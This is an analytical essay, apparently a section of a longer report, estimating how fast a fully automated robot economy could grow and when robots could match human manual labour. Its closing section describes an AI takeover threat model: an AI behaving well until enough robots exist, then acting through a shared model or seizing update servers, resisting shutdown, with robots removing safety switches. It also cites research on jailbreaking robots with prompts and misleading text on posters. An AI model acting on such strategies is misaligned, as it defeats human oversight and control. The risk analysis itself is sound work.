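Binder's calculation greatly improves on the ratio for manufacturing alone, but the two estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates rely on the same government statistics. Prices in 2017 are also only a rough guide to how much steel or machining an industry needs. But Binder reports that tables from other rich countries give similar results, so an oddity of the American economy is unlikely to explain them.

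### How building delays slow growth

A half-finished factory ties up steel and machines without producing anything. This matters far more in an economy that doubles annually than in one that grows by 3 per cent a year.

Let *k* be the growth rate without any delay, and suppose that new capital starts work *τ* years after industry produces it. The capital that comes into use today then depends on how much capital existed *τ* years ago. In an economy growing at rate *g*, that earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gτ*), so

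*g* = *k* · exp(−*gτ*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, we find it by trial and error, which takes only a few rounds. With *k* = 1 and a delay of half a year, *g* is about 0.70, because exp(−0.35) is also about 0.70. Doubling then takes about a year, compared with just over eight months without the delay.

| Growth rate without delay | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
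| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Delays in building factories limit growth more as machines become more productive. With a six-month delay, making machines ten times as productive raises the growth rate less than fourfold. To double every few weeks, an industry would also have to build its factories in weeks.

The relevant delay is the average time that a factory's parts sit unused before it opens, which is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations sit unused for six months but the last machines for almost no time, so the average is about three months. Binder thinks robot crews could build most factories in three to six months, but his summary figures use a more cautious average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These delays and higher costs for mining and energy lower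 the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.59, for a doubling time of 1.2 years. If buildings sat unused for an average of two years, that delay alone would lower the rate to just under 0.5.

### Methods for an economy without human workers

Industry chose its present methods when labour was expensive and people had to be on site. Part 3 of Binder's series examines how fast the economy could grow if industry chose again, using only existing or past methods.

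The most obvious saving is what a business buys for its staff, such as offices, driver's cabs, lunches and payroll services. Better management could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Binder estimates that AI could close only about a third of the measured gap in manufacturing, because some of it reflects location, pricing and data errors.

Industry could also save material for growth by building lighter machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles annually, because after ten years the total stock would be a thousand times larger and the machine would be a tiny part of it.

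Cheap robot labour would also make some old methods attractive again. Companies have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. Binder calculates that the American economy's self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947. In his computer model, industries can therefore choose among methods from five years between 1947 and 2017, wherever the products are similar enough to compare.

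| Methods, with plants running around the clock | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods without staff facilities | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus better management, lighter capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without staff facilities | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Old methods for all comparable goods, with better management and lighter capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

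Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. These rates include delays, but he assumes that builders match the fastest construction times ever achieved and that permits take no time.

The range is less certain than the results of Part 1. Removing staff facilities, the saving Binder trusts most, gives 9.5 months by itself, so every figure in his range depends on at least one less certain step. The upper figures for lighter capital use limits that the AI model Claude estimated for each type of equipment, without measurements to support them. Still, an economy without workers would plausibly allow some savings, and even the time in the first row is shorter than the 1.2 years from Part 1.

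The difference would affect how much time people had to respond. An automated sector that started at 1 per cent of the size of present industry would need between six and seven doublings to match it. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, but only two to four and a half years at the rates in Part 3.

### Why growth might speed up

Binder's first and third parts leave out new technology. In practice, costs usually fall as production grows, and a learning curve shows how much they fall each time total production doubles. If robots and the factories that make them become half as expensive to build, the same industry can build twice as many, so its growth rate doubles.

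Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected learning curves for other products. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times to halve costs. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, which gives almost the same figure. Energy technologies take between two and ten doublings, while computer chips have needed only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think robots are likely to need between one and five doublings.

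Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that costs fall smoothly after that:

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Ten doublings is a thousandfold increase. If the pattern continued for ever, production in the middle case would become infinite in less than five years, so the pattern must break down at some point. Energy, heat and machine size set the eventual limits, which might allow production to double in days or weeks.

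Construction delays would slow the acceleration much earlier. Cheaper robots raise *k* in the delay formula but don't by themselves shorten the construction delay, *τ*. If construction still delayed new capital by six months, the doubling time would be about three months even after a tenfold fall in costs. To sustain the acceleration, learning would have to make construction faster as well as cheaper.

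It is also unclear how much of a learning curve comes from production itself. Solar panels became cheaper partly because researchers worked on them for decades, and an industry that grew a thousandfold in four years would give researchers little time. A huge number of AI researchers might make up for this, as long as they didn't have to wait for slow experiments. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but extrapolating a smooth curve over ten doublings is a weak basis for predicting a date.

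### Would chips hold everything back?

Machines that do people's work need computers to control them, and advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says chip production probably has the longest time lag of the ways AI could help improve AI. Chip plants are slow to build and commission, and a leading plant can take 90 days to finish a wafer.

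Binder replies that chips are too small a part of the economy to slow its growth much. He assumes that a server with eight graphics processors, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace around 130 workers. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a year and a half. If chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can also devote more resources to building them early.

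The assumption about computing is less certain than the one about robots. Binder takes it from a 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If each job took 100 times as much computing, a server would replace only one or two people. At $70,000 per worker per year, the server would take nearly five years to earn back its cost, and chips would limit growth. Binder accepts that a very large error would slow growth substantially, but he expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

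Input-output tables also average the most advanced chips with much simpler ones. A shortage of one kind of lithography machine could therefore stop the best plants from expanding, and the totals would not show it. This is a stronger objection to predictions of fast growth in the first few years than to Binder's long-run rate, which assumes an economy that already has enough chip plants.

### Would it run out of ore or oil?

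The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the objection that producing 30 times as much as today, or about five doublings, would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder's calculations suggest that the objection is right about oil but mostly wrong about metals.

As mines use up the best deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. In his model, this lowers the growth rate by only 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

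Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent now. An economy ten times the present size might have to use ore containing 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes vastly more energy to extract. Before that point, industry could switch much of its wiring to aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable must be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs about half as much.

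Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the reserves. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If they needed twenty times as much, it would fall to 0.23. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

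Electricity could replace most of the oil, but growth would be slower. With all energy from solar panels and four hours of battery storage, Binder's growth rate is 0.45 a year, which means doubling in about 18 months. With nuclear power it is 0.50, or about 17 months. Binder has acknowledged that four hours of storage is too little for a grid that runs mainly on sunlight, so the solar figure is optimistic for present technology.

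This also affects the estimate of four to eight months. Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource depletion for Part 3. Ignoring delays, he estimates in Part 4 that an economy without staff facilities would grow at 1.15 a year with the present energy mix but at only 0.48 with ordinary solar farms. The fastest estimates therefore depend either on burning fossil fuels for a few more doublings or on developing much lighter solar panels, like those in Binder's minimal design.

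### Who would buy it all?

Another objection is that production would stop growing once people had all the goods they wanted, but people today are far from that point. Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. That leaves room for more than three doublings, before counting luxuries that only cheap production would make affordable.

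The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model makes hardly any consumer goods, though. Its factories make machines, metal and buildings for other factories. Its owners might prefer to consume more of the output, which would slow growth. If they reinvested only half, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

Economists have a standard formula for how much people would choose to save. If *λ* is the self-reproduction rate, the chosen growth rate is

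*g* = (*λ* − *ρ*) ÷ *θ*

Here *ρ* measures how much people prefer present consumption to future consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly the value they get from extra consumption falls as they get richer. Most estimates of *θ* lie between 1 and 2. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *θ* = 1.5, the formula reduces 0.59 to about 0.32, which matches Binder's figure and gives a doubling time of 2.2 years.

Rivalry could push savings well above what people would otherwise choose. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour would find it hard to accept falling that far behind, even if its citizens had no use for more factories. AI systems that controlled an industry might have no interest in consumer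 goods. Weak demand would therefore slow growth much more in a peaceful world under human control than in an arms race or an AI takeover.

### Would returns diminish?

In ordinary economies, extra machines become less useful as they outnumber the people who can run them. If labour accounts for 60 per cent of production, the usual rule of thumb, ten times as many machines with the same workforce would multiply output by only about 2.5. But if robots count as workers, labour grows along with capital, and ten times as much of both gives ten times the output.

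The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed theoretical models of growth with advanced AI. They found that growth would accelerate greatly if machines could substitute for people closely enough in production, even without automating research. The size of the effect depends on how closely machines can substitute for people and on factors that don't grow, such as natural resources. The effects of automating research alone are less certain, because new ideas may become harder to find.

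That last problem would limit further acceleration, but it doesn't change Binder's basic result, since copying existing machines requires no new ideas. If fixed resources such as land accounted for 5 per cent of production and nothing could replace them, output per machine would be 29 per cent lower after ten doublings. Growth would slow noticeably but would still be very fast by today's standards.

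The same point weakens the Foundation for American Innovation's other argument, that much higher growth rates should seem implausible because rich countries struggle to sustain even 3 per cent a year. Those countries have workforces that grow slowly or not at all, and the calculations here remove that limit.

### Weak links

The most important objection is that some tasks may resist automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of interdependent tasks, where the scarcest task is a weak link that limits total output. For example, a builder with unlimited bricks still can't finish more houses than the electricians can wire.

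They first apply the model to the past. They estimate that machines have become more productive at least five percentage points a year faster than people, and that most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their productivity would have grown essentially not at all since then, even if the machines they already had kept improving.

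When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, growth accelerates and eventually reaches at least 5 per cent a year, but this takes a long time. Output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They describe the paper as very preliminary, and they call their measure of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT, the weak link in their results.

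Binder replies that if machines took over 19 tasks out of 20, the people who used to do them could all move to the last one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and AI would probably have learned the remaining task by then. The 20-fold figure assumes the strictest kind of weak link, where extra output of one task can't make up at all for a shortage of another. If it could make up for even a little of the shortage, production could grow further.

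However, the reply assumes that the people who lose their jobs can do the remaining work. A bookkeeper can't quickly learn to repair a lithography machine, and if the last tasks are scattered across remote mines and crawl spaces, as Timothy B. Lee expects, getting people there would take time. The number of tasks left also matters a lot. If machines could do only two-thirds of the work, the same reasoning would allow production to triple, which is less than two doublings.

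Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of all output, including services such as childcare and live music that people may want other people to provide. As machines made goods cheaper, a growing share of spending would go to these services, and the total value of output could grow slowly. Binder measures physical output without converting it into money. A country could double its production of steel and drones every year while its official growth rate was much lower. Physical output is the better measure for questions about physical power.

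The rest of the disagreement is about how soon automation would be complete. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. On one of the paths Jones and Tonetti consider, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. But for the first 75 years that path looks almost the same as the others, because automation in their model spreads at a pace based on the past.

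Binder starts from the point where physical production is fully automated, so his result can't show that their pace is wrong. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He writes that this may turn out to be correct, but "it is a claim about technology rather than economics".

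## When could robots match the physical capacity of human workers?

Binder's growth rates describe an economy in which machines already do all the work. Estimating when robots could match human workers' physical capacity also requires knowing how many robots could do as much as the world's manual workers, when the first few million robots that capable will exist, and how quickly their number will double after that. The last two are very uncertain, but labour statistics narrow down the first.

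### How many robots would it take?

Nobody counts the world's manual workers directly. The figures from UN News imply that about 3.6 billion people have jobs. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, counted 916 million people in farming, forestry and fishing in 2023. They made up 26.1 per cent of all workers, which implies a total of about 3.5 billion.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sorts workers by occupation in *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025). Some 40 per cent, or about 1.4 billion people, are in farming or in elementary jobs such as cleaning and carrying, and nearly all of them do manual work. Another 40 per cent are in a middle group that includes bricklayers, cooks and machine operators as well as clerks and shop assistants. The remaining fifth are managers, professionals and technicians. If half of the middle group does manual work, there are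 a little over 2 billion manual workers. The figure ranges from 1.4 billion if none of the middle group is counted to 2.9 billion if all of it is.

Two billion is therefore a reasonable round figure for paid manual work. It excludes unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, which would add a lot, and the manual part of professional jobs such as surgery.

A robot could replace more than one of these workers because it doesn't sleep. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760. If a robot spends a fraction *u* of the year working, at a speed *s* compared with a person, then

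workers replaced by one robot = 8,760 × *u* × *s* ÷ 2,000

| Type of robot | Share of the year at work | Speed compared with a person | Workers replaced | Robots to match 2 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and reliable | 90% | 1.5 | 5.9 | 340 million |
| As fast as a person, reliable | 90% | 1 | 3.9 | 510 million |
| Somewhat slow, with regular repairs | 70% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 930 million |
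| Slow, and idle half the time | 50% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 billion |

Today's robots would do worse than any of these. If the robots in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people and work one shift a day, it would take 4 billion humanoids to match 2 billion workers.

The first two rows suit factories and mines, where machines can run all night. They suit other work less well. A restaurant robot has little to do overnight, a harvest lasts only a few weeks, and a robot that repairs telephone lines spends much of its time travelling.

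On the other hand, many people do by hand what a machine could already do, because their labour is cheap. According to the ILO, farming and elementary jobs employ 65.5 per cent of workers in low-income countries and only around 12 per cent in high-income ones. If the share were 12 per cent everywhere, about 430 million people would do these jobs instead of 1.4 billion. A robot driving a tractor could replace far more people than a robot using a hoe, so with enough tractors the world could need only half as many robots as the table suggests.

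Matching the physical capacity of human workers would therefore take between a few hundred million and about two billion robots under most plausible assumptions. This wide range affects the date less than one might expect.

### From a target to a date

Suppose there are *N₀* capable robots now, and their number doubles every *T* years. The time it takes to reach a target of *N* robots is

*t* = *T* × log₂(*N* ÷ *N₀*)

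Going from 10 million robots to 500 million is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. This takes about 5.6 years if the number of robots doubles every year and about 17 years if it doubles every three years.

Ten million robots is a sensible starting point for the projections. Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if robots become useful at the end of 2027, and new software could also make many older robots capable at once. The next table shows when robots would reach three targets, depending on when 10 million of them can do most manual work.

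| Target | Doubling time | 10 million capable robots in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1 year | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 300 million | 3 years | 2045 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 500 million | 1 year | 2036 | 2041 | 2051 |
| 500 million | 3 years | 2047 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 2 billion | 1 year | 2038 | 2043 | 2053 |
| 2 billion | 3 years | 2053 | 2058 | 2068 |

Quadrupling the target adds two doublings, which delays the date by two years if the doubling time is one year and by six if it is three. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to three delays the 500 million target by 11 years. Any delay in making robots capable delays the date by the same amount, unless factories keep making less capable robots in the meantime and better software later upgrades them.

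The formula also gives a rough earliest date. By the end of 2026 manufacturers will have made about 75,000 humanoids. If all of them became capable immediately, reaching 500 million would take 12.7 more doublings. At the 3.5- to 5.5-fold annual growth that Denain and Rivière derive from wartime production, that would take five to seven years, until sometime between early 2032 and early 2034. But industry would have to keep up that pace for years after it had used up the world's spare gears and factories. An earlier date would require something like Kokotajlo's superintelligence, or a large contribution from machines other than humanoids.

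Cost is a smaller obstacle. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 500 million robots would cost $15 trillion. With a doubling time of one year, half of that would be spent in the final year, equal to about 6 per cent of current annual world output. Governments have spent far larger shares of national output on wars, and the robots would generate income.

Robots also wear out, and the doubling time has to allow for that. If a robot lasts *L* years, the ones that fail this year left the factory *L* years ago, when production was smaller. The share of today's output that goes to replacing them is

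2^(−*L* ÷ *T*)

If robots last three years and their number doubles every year, an eighth of new robots replace worn-out ones, which hardly matters. If their number doubles every three years, half of new robots are replacements, so factories would have to make twice as many as they would if robots lasted forever.

Replacing worn-out robots matters most when production stops growing. If the world made 10 million robots a year and each lasted three years, there would never be more than 30 million in service. Keeping 500 million in service would take 167 million new robots a year, nearly twice the number of cars the world makes. If each lasted ten years, 50 million a year would be enough. Durability, which Timothy B. Lee worries about, therefore affects when robots could match human workers as well as how much they cost.

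### Starting from today's economy

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but a newly automated economy would grow slowly at first because today's industries produce the wrong mix of goods and services. The United States, for example, produces a lot of health care and retail services but relatively few machine tools. Binder has used American input-output tables to model how long it would take to change this mix.

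He begins with a simple version. Investors build an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and they add a fraction *f* of national output to it each year. Let *g* be the self-reproduction rate and *κ* the value of the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. The automated sector produces as much as the whole original economy after

*t* = ln(1 + *gκ* ÷ *f*) ÷ *g*

The United States now spends about 13 per cent of its output on buildings, equipment and other physical capital, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit on *f*. Investment at that rate would double total output in about five years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent, doubling would take about twelve years. The difference is small because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of *f*. Most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment, so even a small group of investors could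 start the process.

His fuller model has 71 industries, and a planner chooses which ones to expand while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level. The planner first expands the industries that make capital goods. The machinery and metals industries double within months, since the United States makes very little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Construction takes longer, and energy takes longest because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

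Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run around the clock and new ones start work immediately, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, again after another 1.4 years, and a third time after another 1.1 years. The first doubling is slowest because the economy has to build the industries that build everything else. Once it has the right mix of industries, it grows at close to its maximum rate.

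But new plants don't start producing immediately. Binder thinks a realistic average delay is 0.3 to 0.5 years, which lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. Some of the output would also go to consumers. The next table includes both effects, with time measured from the start of full automation.

| Maximum share of output invested | Building delay | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after |
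|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

Investing more than about 70 per cent makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, even with generous assumptions. The country has about $50 trillion worth, but most of it is houses, shops, hospitals and the like, which people are using and which would make poor factories.

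In the model, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to about 20 million around year four and to hundreds of millions by year eight. This agrees with the simpler formula, since 20 million robots doubling every year would become 320 million in four more years. The model covers only the United States, which has a workforce of about 170 million people. If each robot does the work of 3.9 people, 300 million robots could do the work of nearly 1.2 billion, more than half of the world target.

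These robot numbers come from the version of the model without building delays, so a realistic date would be a few years later. The model also treats machinery as a few broad industries, so it can't show a shortage of one kind of gear. Binder compares his early figures with Denain and Rivière's and finds them broadly similar, after allowing for the time needed to open the first robot factories. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence about years five to eight, when most of the robots appear.

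The planner also builds only as many robots as its growing industries need, not enough to replace every worker, and they are a small expense compared with power stations and steelworks. A government or company that gave robots higher priority could probably have them sooner. There would be enough energy to run them, because 500 million humanoids using 100 watts each would need less than 0.3 per cent of the world's present supply.

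All these times are counted from the day when machines can do everything. If that happened in 2035, American energy output would double around 2039, and hundreds of millions of robots would exist by the mid-2040s. Binder leaves out two effects. Investors might respond slowly, which would add to the delay. But if companies had already automated much of industry and built more machine tools by then, the first doubling would be quicker.

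### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters have given a date for robots matching human workers. Most have forecast related milestones, and how they define those milestones matters as much as the dates they give.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. Her forecast covers every route to self-sufficient AI, including microscopic machines, so it isn't purely about robots.

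She has since said that she expects AI systems to be able to do AI research unaided within a couple of years, and to contribute more to it than humans a couple of years later. Within another year, she expects human researchers only to slow them down. Systems that capable could learn to operate robots from much less data than today's systems need, and the main remaining work would be making enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. On that schedule, the research stage would end around 2031, leaving about five years for factories to make the machines.

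Lee's median estimate for the same milestone is 50 years. In his published debate with Cotra, he says the earliest timeline that sounds plausible to him is 20 years, and he puts the chance of it happening by then below 10 per cent. He divides the process into building a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and then producing 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He expects the second part to take 10 to 20 years.

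*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, has a much faster timetable. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario was presented as a possible future, not its authors' average expectation. By publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the rapid AI progress that drives the scenario had already moved from 2027 to 2028.

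Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks three of the authors' dates for an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer. All three moved later during 2025, and two moved earlier again in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for a similar milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

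Neither milestone involves a robot, so a forecast for an automated economy must add the time for AI to go from automated coder to superintelligence and then the time to build the factories. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If the physical stages slipped in proportion, AI would be able to do without people in 2031 or 2032 instead of 2030. But software progress is weak evidence that mines and gear factories will keep to the schedule. The group's dates also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

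Metaculus, a website that combines probability estimates from its users, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI in April 2026. By early December the estimates included these:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By what date could a general-purpose robot put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
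| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots and other unmanned land vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

The house-building forecast is the most useful of these for estimating when robots could do general manual work, since building a house combines many trades on a site that nobody has arranged for a machine. If 10 million robots could do that in August 2032, there would be 500 million in 2038 with a doubling time of one year, or in 2049 with a doubling time of three years. However, sixteen forecasters is a very small sample, and the first robot to build a house might be slow, expensive and the only one able to do so.

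Other questions on Metaculus cover easier tasks and cheaper machines. The estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning…* requires a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters raised their estimate of the chance from 45 per cent in late 2025 to 74 per cent by mid-2026. Even so, the estimate for *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which counts only robots for domestic tasks, was about 3.5 million sold before 2031, which would be less than 1 per cent of the 500 million in the example.

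Banks and robot makers publish the largest forecasts, and they have an interest in making the market look big. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, and 3 billion humanoids in the world by 2060. The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030.

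The growth in this investor forecast is slower than it sounds. Steady growth between the bank's first two figures would put about 2.4 million humanoids in the world by the end of 2030. Reaching 3 billion 30 years later would take 10.3 doublings, or one about every 2.9 years. On that path, there would be 500 million humanoids around 2053. The forecast covers sales, so it doesn't show how many of these robots could do most manual jobs.

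### Why the dates differ so much

Most of the 40-year gap between Cotra's and Lee's medians seems to come from different expectations about when robots will be good enough, rather than how fast factories can make them. If the first production run of Lee's human-equivalent robot is 10,000 machines, reaching between 100 million and a billion in 10 to 20 years would require doubling the number every seven to 18 months. That is close to Binder's pace for a fully automated economy and much faster than Bank of America's.

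Cotra asked Lee whether we should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a human's and production was doubling every year. Lee replied that once manufacturing starts to scale up, its growth is "a very predictable thing". He doubts whether the trend has started, because a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't yet a product whose production he would extrapolate. Subtracting one of his estimates from another gives only a rough figure, but it suggests that he expects a suitable prototype to take 30 to 40 years.

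Cotra's date doesn't require extraordinary factories either, if AI needs far fewer robots than it would take to replace every worker. But robots would have to master an extremely broad range of jobs by the mid-2030s, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether they will. Their success rate on new tasks is rising quickly but is still well below what unsupervised work would need, and there is very little public evidence about how long robots last.

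Unlike both, Kokotajlo expects very capable AI within a few years and thinks it would make factories grow much faster than they ever have. These beliefs support each other, since an AI that could solve robotics might also redesign the supply chain, but they are separate claims, and the second has less evidence. Someone could accept his date for superintelligence but assume a doubling time of one year instead of a few months, in which case robots would match the physical capacity of human workers in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

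If capable software arrives late, the final stage might be faster. If robots got better bodies but stayed clumsy until 2045, factories might have made 100 million of them by then for simpler jobs. A software update could turn these into capable workers within days, and their number would have to double only 2.3 more times to reach 500 million. Much of what Lee calls scaling up would already have happened. He regards humanoids as "a canary in the coal mine" for this reason. If employers can put them into more and more jobs, he could see their share of the work rising to 100 per cent after a decade or so. If robotics advances quickly but few companies buy humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people are still essential.

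### Milestones that need fewer robots

Replacing 2 billion workers is a demanding target, and several smaller targets could matter sooner. The next table converts these to robot numbers in the same way, using the headcounts given earlier. The lower numbers are for reliable robots that work as fast as a person, and the higher numbers are for slow robots that are idle half the time.

| Workforce to match | People | Robots needed |
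|---|---|---|
| Plants that assemble 10 million humanoids a year | 40,000–800,000 | 10,000–730,000 |
| The chip industry | 2.2 million | 0.6–2 million |
| Everyone who keeps AI running (taking 30 million from Cotra's "tens of millions") | 30 million | 8–27 million |
| The energy industry | 76 million | 19–69 million |
| All paid manual workers | 2 billion | 510 million–1.8 billion |

The chip and energy totals include engineers and office staff, whose work AI would do without robots, so these industries would need fewer robots than the table shows. The first row covers only final assembly, and the suppliers of gears, motors and metals employ many more people.

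Keeping AI running would take about a sixtieth as many robots as replacing every human worker. That is six fewer doublings, so there would be enough robots six years earlier if their number doubled every year, and 18 years earlier if it doubled every three years. There are 75,000 humanoids today. By early 2036, Cotra's date, there could be 8 million if that number doubled every 16 months, or 27 million if it doubled every 13 months. Humanoid shipments are now doubling in about seven months, so growth could slow by almost half and there could still be 27 million by then. To reach 500 million by the same date, the number of humanoids would have to double in under nine months throughout the period.

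However, the figure of 30 million is for the present AI industry. If AI companies built ten times as many data centres and chip plants, they might need several times as many people or robots to maintain them. An AI whose only goal was survival could let most of that equipment go idle, and would then need fewer.

The number of robots is also a poor measure of AI's self-sufficiency. If Lee is right that scattered jobs will be hard to automate, robots might match the total physical capacity of human workers while AI still depended on a few million humans for unusual repairs.

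The reverse could happen too. If robots became general enough to handle those last jobs while factories still made only a few million a year, owners could send them first to chip plants and power stations, where the robots would earn the most. AI could then maintain itself with 8 million robots while people still did more than 98 per cent of the world's manual work.

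## Who holds physical power once machines do the physical work?

Even if 8 million robots could keep AI running, that wouldn't put AI in charge. Engines took over most of the world's heavy work long ago, and the people who ran them kept their power. Robots could take over the rest without people losing power, as long as people could still give them orders and switch them off.

A human worker can refuse an order. Someone who wants a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd needs most of them to obey, but may need only a password to make a thousand robots do it. Control of a robot economy therefore depends on who can command the machines and whether anyone else can stop them.

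### Many robots, one model

Robot companies have good reasons to run many machines on one model. Data from each robot can improve all the others, and one update can give the whole fleet a new skill. The system that delivers those updates could also carry a fault or a hostile command to every machine.

Suppose one robot in a million develops a dangerous fault of its own. In a fleet of 500 million, that makes 500 robots scattered around the world, which local police could deal with. If the fault is in a model that all the robots share, it could affect the whole fleet within the same hour.

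An AI that wanted control would then not need the hidden factories in Turchin's and Karnofsky's stories. People would build the robots, put them to work in ports and power stations, and let AI direct them because that was cheaper. The AI would have to behave well until there were enough robots in the right places. It could then act through the shared model or take over the system that sends out updates.

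People might find it hard to stop the machines. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes. If a million volunteers each disabled 100 robots a day, they would need five days to disable a fleet of 500 million, provided the robots didn't prevent it. A permanent network link would allow a much faster shutdown, but anyone who captured the link would control the fleet. Cutting the link might not stop the robots, because some of their control software has to run on or near them to react in time. Robots that can repair one another could also remove one another's safety switches.

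A mobile robot that runs for two hours on a battery charge will stop the same day if people cut the power to its charger. This is a strong safeguard as long as people run the grid, but it becomes weak if robots take over that work.

Human attackers could use the same routes as a hostile AI, and commercial robots already have known security flaws. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which users could talk four-legged robots and driving assistants out of their safety rules, as they can with chatbots. Some commercial robots also revealed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. Alt and colleagues cite real-world trials in which text on posters and bags misled robots under different lighting and from different distances and angles.

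These experiments show that a robot's safety training is easy to get around, but not that anyone could seize a fleet, since a poster can mislead only the robots that see it. A company's update servers would be a more valuable target, and protecting them depends more on ordinary computer security than on how a robot reads signs.

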